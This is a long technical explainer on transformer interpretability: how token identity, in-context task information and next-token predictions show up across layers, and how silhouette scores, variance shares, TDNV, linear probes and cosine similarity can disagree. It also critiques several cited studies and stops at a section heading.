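# How token identity and task information change across transformer layers

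## Token, task and prediction in a transformer's layers

A transformer is a neural network that keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each position in a sequence and revises every vector at each layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design and tested it on machine translation. Most large language models now use it. In a language model, each vector starts out representing the word or word fragment at its position, and the model uses the final version to predict what comes next. As the layers revise it, the vector takes in information from the surrounding text. If that text contains worked examples of a task, such as capitalizing letters, the vector can come to reflect which task the examples follow. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained networks, record the vectors at each layer and measure how much they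 reflect the current word, the task, and the next word.

### From token to prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257. A table called the embedding matrix stores a learned vector, or embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. Many models add a second vector that marks the token's position in the text. In the largest version of GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 layers. Its successor, GPT-3, has vectors of 12,288 numbers and 96 layers.

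The vector that the model holds for one position after a given layer is a hidden state. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the work of a layer as two additions. With $h^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$:

$$h^{\text{mid}} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{Attention}, \qquad h^{(\ell)} = h^{\text{mid}} + \text{FeedForward}(h^{\text{mid}})$$

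An earlier token can affect the hidden state at a later position only through attention. An attention head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1. It then multiplies each vector by its weight and by a learned matrix, and adds up the results. A layer has several heads and adds their outputs together. The feed-forward block, which many papers call the MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

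Modern models normalise the input to each block. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and some other models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. Either way, the block receives a vector of standard length, but normalisation doesn't change the length of the hidden state itself.

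After the last layer and a final normalisation, the unembedding matrix converts the hidden state into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary item. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Because each block adds its output to what was there before, the hidden state is a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this total the residual stream. If $F_\ell$ stands for everything that layer $\ell$ adds at a position, the final hidden state of a model with $L$ layers is

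$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_L$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the embedding.

All the hidden states at a position have the same number of entries, so nothing stops a researcher from applying the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to one from the middle of the network. This is early exit. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed the simplest version in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*, and called it the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, express it as a deletion. The model's true output, seen from layer $\ell$, is

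$$\text{Norm}\left(h^{(\ell)} + F_{\ell+1} + \dots + F_L\right) W_U$$

with $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix, and the logit lens drops every $F$ to leave $\text{Norm}(h^{(\ell)})\,W_U$. The result is the prediction the model would make if its remaining layers added nothing.

The remaining layers also add to the hidden state, and their average contribution may be far from zero. If so, the unembedding matrix receives a vector unlike those it handled in training, and Belrose and colleagues point out that its output may be nonsense. Different layers may also represent the same feature along different directions. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects for both problems by training a separate linear map and offset for each layer. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects more generally that each layer's update is added to the hidden state but depends non-linearly on it, so the architecture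 doesn't guarantee that applying the final map to a middle hidden state gives a meaningful result. The reliability of early exit therefore has to be judged from its results. Even if it yields gibberish at layer 10, the prediction may be present there in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't decode correctly.

### Next-token models and masked-token models

The GPT and Llama models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the ones before it. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, state that such a model predicts the token at position $t$ from the final hidden state at position $t-1$. The hidden state at each position therefore starts from one token and must end up representing a prediction of the next.

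In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a masked language model by picking 15 percent of the tokens in each training sequence at random and having the model predict the original token at each picked position from the context on both sides. They replaced a picked token with a mask symbol 80 percent of the time, replaced it with a random token 10 percent of the time, and left it unchanged the remaining 10 percent. When BERT processes ordinary text with no masks, the input and target tokens at each position are the same, so a finding about how a masked language model treats its input token may not hold for GPT, which predicts the next token.

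Voita and colleagues add that a hidden state in a next-token model is used both to make the prediction at its own position and, through attention, to help compute the hidden states at later positions. A token's identity may help little in predicting the next token but still be needed several words later, when the text calls for that token again. But attention in a given layer uses hidden states from the layer just below, so the identity only has to be preserved until the layer where another position copies it.

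The input token and the next token are correlated even before any layer acts. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which multiplies the embedding directly by the unembedding matrix. The best such a model can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every full-sized transformer contains the same direct path, since the embedding is one of the terms in the running total. In ordinary text, then, hidden states that share an input token also tend to share likely next tokens, so a researcher who finds a group of such states cannot tell from the group alone which of the two explains it.

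### One query, two tasks

Prompts with worked examples let researchers vary the prediction while keeping the input token fixed. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented GPT-3. In this setup, the prompt contains an instruction, some demonstrations of a task, or both, and the model continues with a new case without any change to its weights. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, and they left open whether the model learns a task from them or recognises one from its training.

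Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, give a pair of prompts small enough to take apart:

- a → b, b → c, c →
- a → A, b → B, c →

The demonstrations in the first prompt pair each letter with the next one, so the right continuation for the new case, c (the query), is d. Those in the second pair each letter with its capital, so the right continuation is C. Both prompts end in the same arrow, and Jiang and colleagues study the hidden state at that position because the model predicts the answer from it.

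This hidden state has three labels. Its input token is the arrow, and the letter c is the input token one position earlier. Its task is the rule that the demonstrations follow. Its next token is the answer, meaning either the correct answer or the model's prediction, which may be wrong. Two more prompts of the same kind show how one label can change while another stays the same.

| Prompt | Input token at the end | Query | Task | Next token |
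|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → b, b → c, c → | → | c | next letter | d |
| a → A, b → B, c → | → | c | to uppercase | C |
| a → b, b → c, e → | → | e | next letter | f |
| c → b, d → c, e → | → | e | previous letter | d |

If the final hidden states for the d and C prompts lie far apart at some layer, the distance could reflect the task or the answer, because both differ. The prompt that ends in f has the same task as the original next-letter prompt but a different answer, while the previous-letter prompt has a different task but the same answer, d. The two next-letter prompts should lie close together if the final hidden states group by task, and the two prompts with the answer d should lie close together if they group by next token. An experiment that uses the same query throughout cannot cleanly separate task from answer, because each task then has its own answer (except where rules happen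 to agree on that query).

The final arrow has the same embedding in the d prompt and the C prompt, and the same position if the tokeniser splits both prompts into the same number of tokens. Its hidden states in the two prompts are then identical before the first layer. Feed-forward processing at that position cannot make identical vectors differ, so any later difference must come from attention to the demonstrations.

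### Where the vectors lie and what they reveal

Silhouette scores (which compare distances within and between labelled groups) and shares of variance show which label best explains where the hidden states lie as depth grows. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on hidden states, show which labels a researcher can still read out of them. These results are not interchangeable, as a toy case with two numbers per vector shows.

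Suppose the first number is +10 for one task and −10 for the other, and the second number is +0.1 for one input token and −0.1 for the other, with every combination equally common. On a plot, the points form two tight clusters, one for each task. The task accounts for 99.99 percent of the variance and the token for about 0.01 percent, but a classifier can still identify the token every time from the sign of the second number.

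If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the second number, the token's share of the variance hardly changes, but the same classifier is right only about 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. How well a classifier can read a label depends on what else varies along the direction that carries the label, which a share of total variance does not measure. A fall in the share of variance due to the input token is therefore weak evidence that the model has discarded the token.

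### Why gradual change is the default

The residual stream is a sum, which gives some reason to expect hidden states to change slowly. At every depth, the sum includes the embedding and the output of every earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues write that information persists "unless another layer actively deletes it". *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) concludes that attention heads many layers later can therefore recover what an earlier layer wrote at some position.

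*interpreting GPT* offers two reasons why training should favour small steps. First, a layer that adds nothing passes its input on unchanged, so the architecture makes it easy to preserve a vector. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours spreading a change over many layers. If the penalty grew with the square of each layer's change, one step of size 1 would incur a penalty of 1, while ten steps of size 0.1 would incur 0.1 in total. These reasons suggest only a tendency, because nothing in the design prevents a layer from adding a vector much larger than the one it received, and a single such layer could rearrange everything.

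How long content lasts also depends on how much space the vectors have. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that theorists who build transformers by hand can make the vectors as long as they like, and typically let each layer write only to entries that are still zero. No layer then overwrites another, and the original token can still be read at the last layer. Trained models have less space. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the feed-forward blocks so far have contained about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. They suspect that some neurons and attention heads clear space by adding the negative of what is already there.

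Early content can fade because later layers cancel it or outweigh it. To cancel it, a layer must add a vector of the same length pointing the opposite way. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* argues that this is generally hard for a model, with exceptions such as the marker at the start of a text, where the content is always the same. Outweighing leaves the content in place but reduces its share of the total. If the embedding has length 1 and later layers add a total of length 10 at right angles to it, the embedding is still fully present, but after normalisation it makes up only about a tenth of the vector's length. Complete cancellation would leave a probe no trace of the embedding unless other parts of the sum held a copy. Outweighing shifts the hidden states but can leave the input token as easy to read as before.

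## Measuring clusters, shares of variance and linear decodability

Silhouette scores, shares of variance and linear probes often give different results for which layer most strongly carries a label such as token or task. An example with just four hidden states can show how each measure works and why the results differ.

### A four-state example

Suppose a model reads one of two tokens, written $s = +1$ or $s = -1$, under one of two tasks, written $t = +1$ or $t = -1$. Task $+1$ asks for the same sign back and task $-1$ asks for the opposite sign, so the correct answer is the product $st$. Each combination of token and task produces one hidden state with three numbers:

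$$h = (p\,s,\;\; q\,t,\;\; r\,st)$$

The constants $p$, $q$ and $r$ set how far the token, the task and the answer move the state. Three settings stand for three depths in a network:

- Stage 1, where the token dominates: $p = 3$, $q = 0.5$, $r = 0$.
- Stage 2, where the task dominates: $p = 1$, $q = 2$, $r = 0$.
- Stage 3, where the answer dominates: $p = 1$, $q = 1$, $r = 3$.

### Silhouette scores

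For one hidden state, let $a$ be its average distance to the other states in its own group, and $b$ its average distance to the states in the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the score for a layer is the average over all states. The score runs from −1 to 1. Tight groups that lie far apart score close to 1, and overlapping groups score close to 0. A negative score means that a typical state lies closer to another group than to its own.

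At stage 1, two states with the same token are 1 apart. Each is 6 from the state with the other token and the same task, and 6.08 from the state that differs in both. Grouping by token therefore gives $a = 1$ and $b = 6.04$, for a silhouette score of 0.83. Grouping by task gives $a = 6$ and $b = 3.54$, for a score of −0.41. At stage 2, the token score falls to −0.19 and the task score rises to 0.53. At stage 3, both scores are −0.28, and grouping by answer gives 0.55.

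Task information is present at stage 1 despite the negative silhouette score, because the sign of the second number identifies the task exactly. Each task group contains both tokens, so a large distance between the tokens spreads out each task group and lowers the score. When an experiment pairs every token with every task, a label's silhouette score can fall from one layer to the next merely because another label's effect has grown.

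### Shares of variance

The law of total variance splits the spread of a set of hidden states into a part within groups and a part between them. With $n$ states, overall mean $\mu$, and $n_g$ states with mean $\mu_g$ in group $g$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert h_i - \mu \rVert^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert h_i - \mu_{g(i)} \rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\lVert \mu_g - \mu \rVert^2$$

The last term divided by the left-hand side is the label's share of the variance.

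An experiment with two labels needs a finer split. Let $\mu_s$ be the mean of all states with token $s$, $\mu_t$ the mean of all states with task $t$, and $\mu_{st}$ the mean of the states with both. If every combination occurs equally often, the total variance is the sum of four averages:

| Part | What is averaged |
|---|---|
| Token | $\lVert \mu_s - \mu \rVert^2$ |
| Task | $\lVert \mu_t - \mu \rVert^2$ |
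| Interaction | $\lVert \mu_{st} - \mu_s - \mu_t + \mu \rVert^2$ |
| Remainder | $\lVert h - \mu_{st} \rVert^2$ |

The interaction is whatever depends on the combination of token and task beyond the sum of their separate effects. In the four-state example, the parts are $p^2$, $q^2$, $r^2$ and 0. The token's share is $9/9.25$, or 97 percent, at stage 1. The task's share is 80 percent at stage 2, and the interaction's share is 82 percent at stage 3. The interaction coincides with the answer here because the answer is the product of token and task. In a real model, the interaction could also include anything else that depends on their combination.

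In ordinary text, some tokens generally occur more often under one task than under another. The token and task parts of the variance then overlap, and the four parts no longer sum to the total. Researchers avoid this with artificial prompts that pair every token with every task equally often.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) studies hidden states in models that must infer a task from context. It uses a simpler statistic, the remainder alone, which is the fraction of the total variance left after fixing both the task and the current token. A small value means that task and token together account for nearly all the variance, but their effects may or may not add. In the four-state example, the fraction is 0 at every stage, even though the states have no interaction at stage 2 and consist mostly of interaction at stage 3. The study therefore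 uses a separate analysis of variance to test whether the effects add.

A label's share of variance also depends on how many groups it has. If a researcher assigns $n$ states to $G$ groups at random, the label's expected share is $(G-1)/(n-1)$. With 500 groups of two states each, a meaningless label would account for about half of the variance. This matters most for token identity, which can take thousands of values. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, a study of how language models distribute variance among next tokens and their categories, Abrahao (2026) includes only tokens that occur at least 50 times, which keeps the inflation to about 2 percent.

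### Variance relative to distance

Class-distance normalized variance (CDNV) compares two groups at a time. It divides their average internal variance by the squared distance between their means:

$$\text{CDNV} = \frac{\text{var}_1 + \text{var}_2}{2\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}$$

Jiang and colleagues, who credit the measure to earlier work by Galanti and colleagues on classification, treat each in-context task as a class. Their task-distance normalized variance (TDNV) adds up this ratio over all ordered pairs of different tasks:

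$$\text{TDNV} = \sum_{t}\sum_{t' \neq t} \frac{\text{var}_t + \text{var}_{t'}}{2\,\lVert \mu_t - \mu_{t'} \rVert^2}$$

A lower TDNV means tighter, better separated task clusters. With two tasks, the sum counts the one pair twice. In the four-state example, TDNV equals $(p^2 + r^2)/(2q^2)$, which is 18 at stage 1, 0.125 at stage 2 and 5 at stage 3. Jiang and colleagues found that TDNV also falls and then rises across the layers of trained models. The example shows two ways TDNV can rise. From stage 2 to stage 3, the task means move closer together and the answer spreads out the states within each task.

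For two groups of equal size, CDNV and the share of variance can each be computed from the other, because the share equals $1/(1 + 4\,\text{CDNV})$. With more groups, the two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose three tasks each have an internal variance of 1, with means at 0, 0.1 and 10 on a line. The task label accounts for 96 percent of the variance, which suggests excellent separation, but TDNV is about 200, almost all of it from the two tasks whose means nearly coincide.

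TDNV is a sum over ordered pairs of tasks, so adding tasks tends to raise it. Five tasks have 20 such pairs, and comparisons between task sets of different sizes should use the average per pair. TDNV also depends on the number of prompts. With 100 prompts per task, the number Jiang and colleagues sampled, two tasks with identical true means would still have slightly different sample means, so their term would be about 50 instead of infinite.

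### Linear probes

A linear probe gives each possible label $k$ a score, $w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $h$ is the hidden state, and predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights $w_k$ and offsets $b_k$ while the language model stays fixed. With two labels, the probe divides the space of hidden states with a flat boundary.

Token and task are linearly decodable at all three stages of the example, token from the sign of the first number and task from the sign of the second. The answer is linearly decodable only at stage 3. At stages 1 and 2, the two states with answer $+1$ are at opposite corners of a rectangle, and so are the two with answer $-1$. A linear probe that decoded the answer would have to give the first pair positive scores and the second pair negative scores. But the hidden states in each pair add up to zero, so each pair's scores add up to twice the offset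 $b$, which can't be both positive and negative. A linear classifier can therefore get at most three of the four states right.

Although the probe doesn't detect the answer at stage 2, the hidden state already contains it, because multiplying the signs of the first two numbers gives the answer. The change from stage 2 to stage 3 adds no information about the answer, but puts it in a form that a linear map can extract. That form matters in a transformer because the unembedding matrix is linear.

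Probes on real hidden states need to be tested on data that was not used to train them. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested whether probes can distinguish true answers from hallucinated ones using hidden states. The experiment used three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four benchmarks of 400 items each. Each probe was trained on 70 percent of a benchmark, or 280 items, but the hidden states had at least 3,584 dimensions. A linear classifier with that many dimensions can almost always fit 280 points perfectly, even if the labels are random, so training accuracy would not be evidence that the hidden states separate true answers from hallucinated ones.

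On held-out items, the best linear probe in each of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark reached an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes with two hidden layers never beat the linear ones by more than 0.01, which suggests the signal is close to linear.

Held-out accuracy can still reflect what the probe learned by itself. If a label mostly follows from the word, a probe can recognise each word and memorise its label, even when the model computes nothing about the label. One control gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trains a second probe on those labels. High held-out accuracy on this control shows that the probe can memorise, and only the extra accuracy on the real labels is evidence about the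 model. A simpler control shuffles the labels across items. Accuracy should then drop to chance, and if it doesn't, test items have probably leaked into training.

Aiersilan reports neither control, though they would help with one benchmark. Its 400 synthetic items come from 78 facts, with one true and one false statement for each, which makes only 156 statements. If the other 244 items are repeats, a random split places copies of the same statement in both the training and test sets, and a probe could score close to 1.000 by memorization alone.

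### Where the measures disagree

The results for the four states, side by side:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance: token | 97% | 20% | 9% |
| Variance: task | 3% | 80% | 9% |
| Variance: interaction | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Silhouette: token | 0.83 | −0.19 | −0.28 |
| Silhouette: task | −0.41 | 0.53 | −0.28 |
| Silhouette: answer | −0.42 | −0.33 | 0.55 |
| TDNV for task | 18 | 0.125 | 5 |
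| Linearly decodable | token, task | token, task | token, task, answer |

The earlier example with two numbers per vector showed that a label can account for little of the variance and still be easy to decode, so the token's falling scores don't mean that its identity has been lost. But probes alone would show no difference between stages 1 and 2, even though the states have completely regrouped. A claim that a model "moves from token to task" can be about how the states are arranged or about which labels a classifier can recover from them, and it should be clear which is meant.

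The gap between cluster measures and linear decodability widens when hidden states have many dimensions. If we make many noisy copies of each state at stage 2, with a total noise variance of 100 spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, the task's share of the variance drops from 80 to about 4 percent and its silhouette from 0.53 to about 0.04. Along the task direction, however, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32, while the two tasks sit at $+2$ and $-2$, so a probe with enough training data would make practically no errors. A task in a real model can therefore have a silhouette near zero and still be perfectly decodable.

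None of these measures shows whether the model uses a label. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, trained a probe on the output of a single attention head in Mistral-7B to predict how demographic groups answer survey questions. The probe's predictions were 21 to 31 percent closer to the real survey results than the model's own answers were. Yet replacing a person's entire demographic identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2 percent of their error. To show that a model uses a label, researchers need to intervene, for example by changing a hidden state and measuring how the prediction changes.

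### Vectors that share one direction

Many studies compare hidden states by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Appending a fourth number, always equal to 100, to each of the four states doesn't change the distances between them, the variance shares, the TDNV or the labels that a probe can read. But it makes the cosine similarity of every pair at least 0.998, whatever their tokens and tasks.

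Hidden states in trained transformers have a milder form of this problem. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each one as a vector $\mu$ common to the whole layer, plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The cosine similarity of two unrelated states is then roughly

$$\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \sigma^2 d}$$

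If the common vector is twice as long as the typical noise vector, the formula gives 0.8. Averaging the hidden states over a text inflates the similarity further, because the average keeps $\mu$ and cancels much of the noise, so longer texts look more alike whatever they contain. For two unrelated texts of ten tokens each, dividing the noise term by 10 gives 0.98.

The common vector also changes with depth. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives measurements for GPT-2, based on the average hidden state of each token type. The mean of these averages grows in length from 35 to 379 across the layers. A token type's average typically lies about 0.8 times this length from the mean in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last layer. By the formula above, these ratios imply a raw cosine similarity between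 unrelated tokens of about 0.61 in the middle of the network and 0.92 at the end. A plot of raw similarity against depth would therefore show tokens converging, even if their arrangement around the common mean stayed the same.

The usual remedy is to subtract the mean before computing the cosine. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), this reduced the average similarity between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002 in layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them like tokens, show the same effect. In *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), subtracting the mean reduced the average similarity between patches in the last block of ViT-B/16 from 0.686 to 0.005.

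Centering can also distort a comparison. Robbani measured how well distances between demographic groups inside Mistral-7B matched distances between the groups' survey answers. Subtracting the mean raised the correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 when all groups were pooled, but lowered it within each of the three types of group that Robbani checked, such as combinations of age and party. Robbani concluded that the pooled gain came from differences in scale between the types and left centering out of the analysis.

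The shared direction is also not necessarily a flaw in the model. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that spreading vectors evenly in all directions is not always compatible with clusters or linear classification. It is a mistake, though, to treat a high raw cosine as evidence that two particular states have something in common.

### Word identity in the embedding layer

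Aiersilan also computed a separation ratio at each layer, which is the distance between the mean hidden states of true and false answers divided by the average spread within each class. The ratio requires no training, and Aiersilan presents it as independent support for the probes. In the paper's appendix, the ratio is highest at block 0, the output of the embedding matrix, in 6 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, although Aiersilan writes that it rises through the early blocks and then levels off in all models and datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER, a benchmark of claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes, the ratio peaks at block 0 while the linear probe does best at block 17.

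Before any attention, the hidden state at the end of an answer contains only the embedding of the answer's last token, so it cannot show whether the model has judged the claim to be true. If true and false answers separate at this point, it must be because they end in different tokens, or in the same tokens with different frequencies. Aiersilan also attributes the early peaks to word identity, and notes that the two classes overlap heavily in plots of the early layers.

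Chance also produces some separation. Two groups of 200 items formed at random would have means about 0.1 spreads apart, so a ratio near 0.1 may be due to chance. A probe trained on the embeddings measures how well word identity alone predicts the class. For later layers, only an improvement over that baseline can come from what the layers compute.

### Three artefacts in Abrahao's audit

In image classifiers, the hidden states of each class tend to contract around their mean late in training, and the class means spread out until they have equal length and every pair forms the same angle. This is called neural collapse. Abrahao reported signs of it in language models, then audited the work, withdrew it before review, and published the errors with new measurements.

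One error follows from centering. Take $K$ group means and subtract their average, so that the resulting vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$ add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is then also zero:

$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_k v_k \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_k \lVert v_k \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} v_j \cdot v_k$$

If all the vectors have the same length, dividing through gives an average pairwise cosine of exactly $-1/(K-1)$, which is also the value that neural collapse predicts. Abrahao found an average of about −0.10 for ten categories, close to the ideal −0.111, and took it as evidence of collapse, but random groupings of the same data came at least as close to the ideal value. With two groups the value is always −1, as it is for the centred task means at every stage of the four-state example. Evidence of equal angles has to come from how much the individual cosines vary around their average.

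The identity also matters for interpreting Krishna Kumar's results. In the larger model ViT-L/16, centred similarity is −0.004 in each of the first nine blocks, and Krishna Kumar interprets such a low plateau as a working space where the model extracts features. A standard image for these models yields 196 patches, for which the identity gives $-1/195$, or about −0.005, whatever the patches represent. If the subtracted mean covers the same patches, only differences in length can move the average away from that value. The later rise to 0.11 would then show that some centred vectors had become much longer than others, and it would be weaker evidence that the patches had grown more alike.

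Another error came from a variant of CDNV that divides the variance by the fourth power of the distance between means. Doubling every hidden state leaves ordinary CDNV unchanged, because the numerator and denominator both grow by a factor of 4. In the variant, the denominator grows by a factor of 16, so the score falls to a quarter even though the states are arranged the same way. Under this variant, the larger models in the Pythia family appeared to have up to 145 times less variance within categories than the smaller ones, and the models' ranking on this score exactly matched their ranking on text prediction. Abrahao attributes a factor of 64 in this difference to the width of the hidden states, which have 512 dimensions in the smallest model and 4,096 in the largest. Ordinary CDNV showed a flat or slightly reversed trend.

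The earlier work also ran a check with grammatical categories instead of clusters, but the check used the same variant and reproduced the false trend. The variant can also produce false trends in comparisons between layers. If all distances in GPT-2 grew in proportion to the common mean, by a factor of about 11 from the first layer to the last, the variant would fall more than a hundredfold even if the states clustered in the same way throughout.

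The remaining error is to treat the tightness of clusters found by an algorithm as strong evidence of learned categories. The k-means algorithm divides points into compact groups. Abrahao compared the variance within these groups to the variance within random groups of the same points. On the full vocabulary, the k-means groups were 703 to 865 times tighter. Abrahao then generated random points from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the real data but no linguistic structure of their own. On these points, the k-means groups were still 458 to 769 times tighter than random ones. Across all the comparisons, the ratio for the real data was 1.1 to 1.75 times the ratio for the Gaussian points.

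Abrahao considers this a strict test, because genuine categories affect the covariance, which the Gaussian points share. The excess is therefore a lower bound. This problem affects silhouette scores for token and task less, since the researcher fixes those labels before looking at the hidden states. These scores still need a comparison, such as the same score for shuffled labels or an untrained network.

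### When the measures agree

Yue, Kayande and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Whisper for Dysarthric Speech in Detection and Assessment*, studied Whisper, a transformer that transcribes speech. They used several of these measures to find the layer of its 24-layer encoder at which speech with and without dysarthria, a speech disorder with neurological causes, differs most. They used recordings of 8 speakers with dysarthria and 7 without, and averaged the hidden states of each recording over time.

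The silhouette score peaked around layer 13. Linear classifiers did best at layers 13 to 15, where they identified dysarthric speech with 94.4 percent accuracy, compared with at most 82.8 percent for classifiers using standard acoustic features. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the label, peaked at layer 13. Yue and colleagues argue that this agreement makes the choice of layer more reliable because the measures rest on different principles.

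The agreement does make it unlikely that the peak is an artifact of one formula. However, the full set of hidden states can never gain information about the label with depth, because each layer computes its output entirely from the layer below. Any apparent rise in mutual information must come from the averaging over time or from how the team estimated it. The layers can only make the label easier to extract, as with the answer in the four-state example.

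All the measures also used the same recordings and labels, so they share any confound in the data. Yue and colleagues balanced the two classes across training and test sets but don't mention keeping each speaker's recordings in only one set. Because every speaker has a single label, a layer that distinguishes 15 voices well could score highly on all three measures even if it represented nothing about dysarthria in general. Testing the classifiers on speakers absent from training would show whether the scores reflect dysarthria or speaker identity.

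## How well the input token can be recovered at each depth

Before the first layer, anyone with the embedding matrix can look up the input token from the hidden state. After that, the recovery rate depends on the layer and the model's training objective, and heavily on the method used to recover the token.

### History: two studies from 2019

Voita and colleagues trained one six-layer architecture for three purposes: next-token prediction, masked-token prediction, and encoding English sentences for translation. At each layer, they estimated the mutual information between the input token $x$ and the hidden state $h$:

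$$I(x; h) = \text{Entropy}(x) - \text{Entropy}(x \mid h)$$

The second term is the uncertainty about the token that remains once the hidden state is known. Estimating it requires counting how often each hidden state occurs with each token, but a vector of 512 numbers hardly ever occurs twice. Voita and colleagues therefore gathered hidden states from 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters with k-means, and used the cluster number in place of the hidden state. If all 1,000 tokens were equally common and each cluster contained only one token, the cluster number would provide about 10 bits of information about the token.

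In the next-token model, the estimate fell with depth. It fell much less sharply in the translation encoder, probably because the decoder needs the exact words. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

These measurements used unmasked text, where the token a masked language model receives is also the one it should predict. Voita and colleagues then replaced some input tokens at random, so that the two differed. At those positions, deeper layers held less information about the random token and more about the original. The recovery in the top layers is therefore better explained by the model forming its prediction than by a stored copy of the input returning.

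Mutual information is hard to estimate from a finite sample, so Voita and colleagues added a second test. For each of 100 words, they mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of the ten words with the most similar embeddings, such as "are", "was" and "were" for "is". They measured what share of a hidden state's nearest neighbours came from the same word. Neighbours picked at random would match about 10 percent of the time. The resulting curves closely resembled those for mutual information.

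But k-means and nearest neighbours both depend on distances, so both scores, like silhouette scores, can fall merely because content from the context grows.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used trained maps as well as distances to recover input tokens from hidden states. They ran 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, totaling 21,723 tokens, through the 12-layer BERT. For each hidden state, they looked for the nearest input vector within the same example. An example has 58 tokens on average, so a random guess would be right about 2 percent of the time.

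With no training, this lookup worked well up to layer 4 and then got steadily worse. Brunner and colleagues then trained a linear map for each layer to turn hidden states back into input vectors before the lookup. When they used cosine similarity to find the nearest vector, the map recovered 93 percent of tokens at the last layer. A non-linear network with 1,000 hidden units did about as well. So a linear map could still recover most of the tokens that the untrained lookup missed.

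Brunner and colleagues also tested each map on layers it had not been trained on. The map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70 percent of tokens at layers 11 and 12. The map trained on layer 12 recovered 94 percent at its own layer and an even higher share at almost all earlier layers. One explanation is that the layer-12 map has to rely on directions that carry the token through all twelve layers, while the layer-1 map can also use directions that later layers overwrite. Maps trained on layer 11 did poorly at layer 12, which they attribute to BERT's second training task, judging whether one sentence follows another. That task uses only the final hidden state at the first position.

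The 93 percent figure comes from a fairly easy test, because the lookup chooses among the few dozen tokens of one example, not the whole vocabulary. The input vectors also include position vectors, so a map that recovered only the position could find the right answer without any information about the word. Brunner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3, which makes it unlikely that position explains the whole result. Like other results for masked models on unmasked text, this one may not hold for next-token models.

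Brunner and colleagues also used gradients to measure how sensitive each hidden state is to each input vector. For the hidden state $h_j$ at position $j$ and the input vector $x_i$ at position $i$, the contribution is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial h_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more in 30 percent of cases. The linear map failed to recover the position's own token far less often than that, so a token can contribute little and still be easy to recover.

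### Swapping one token in BERT

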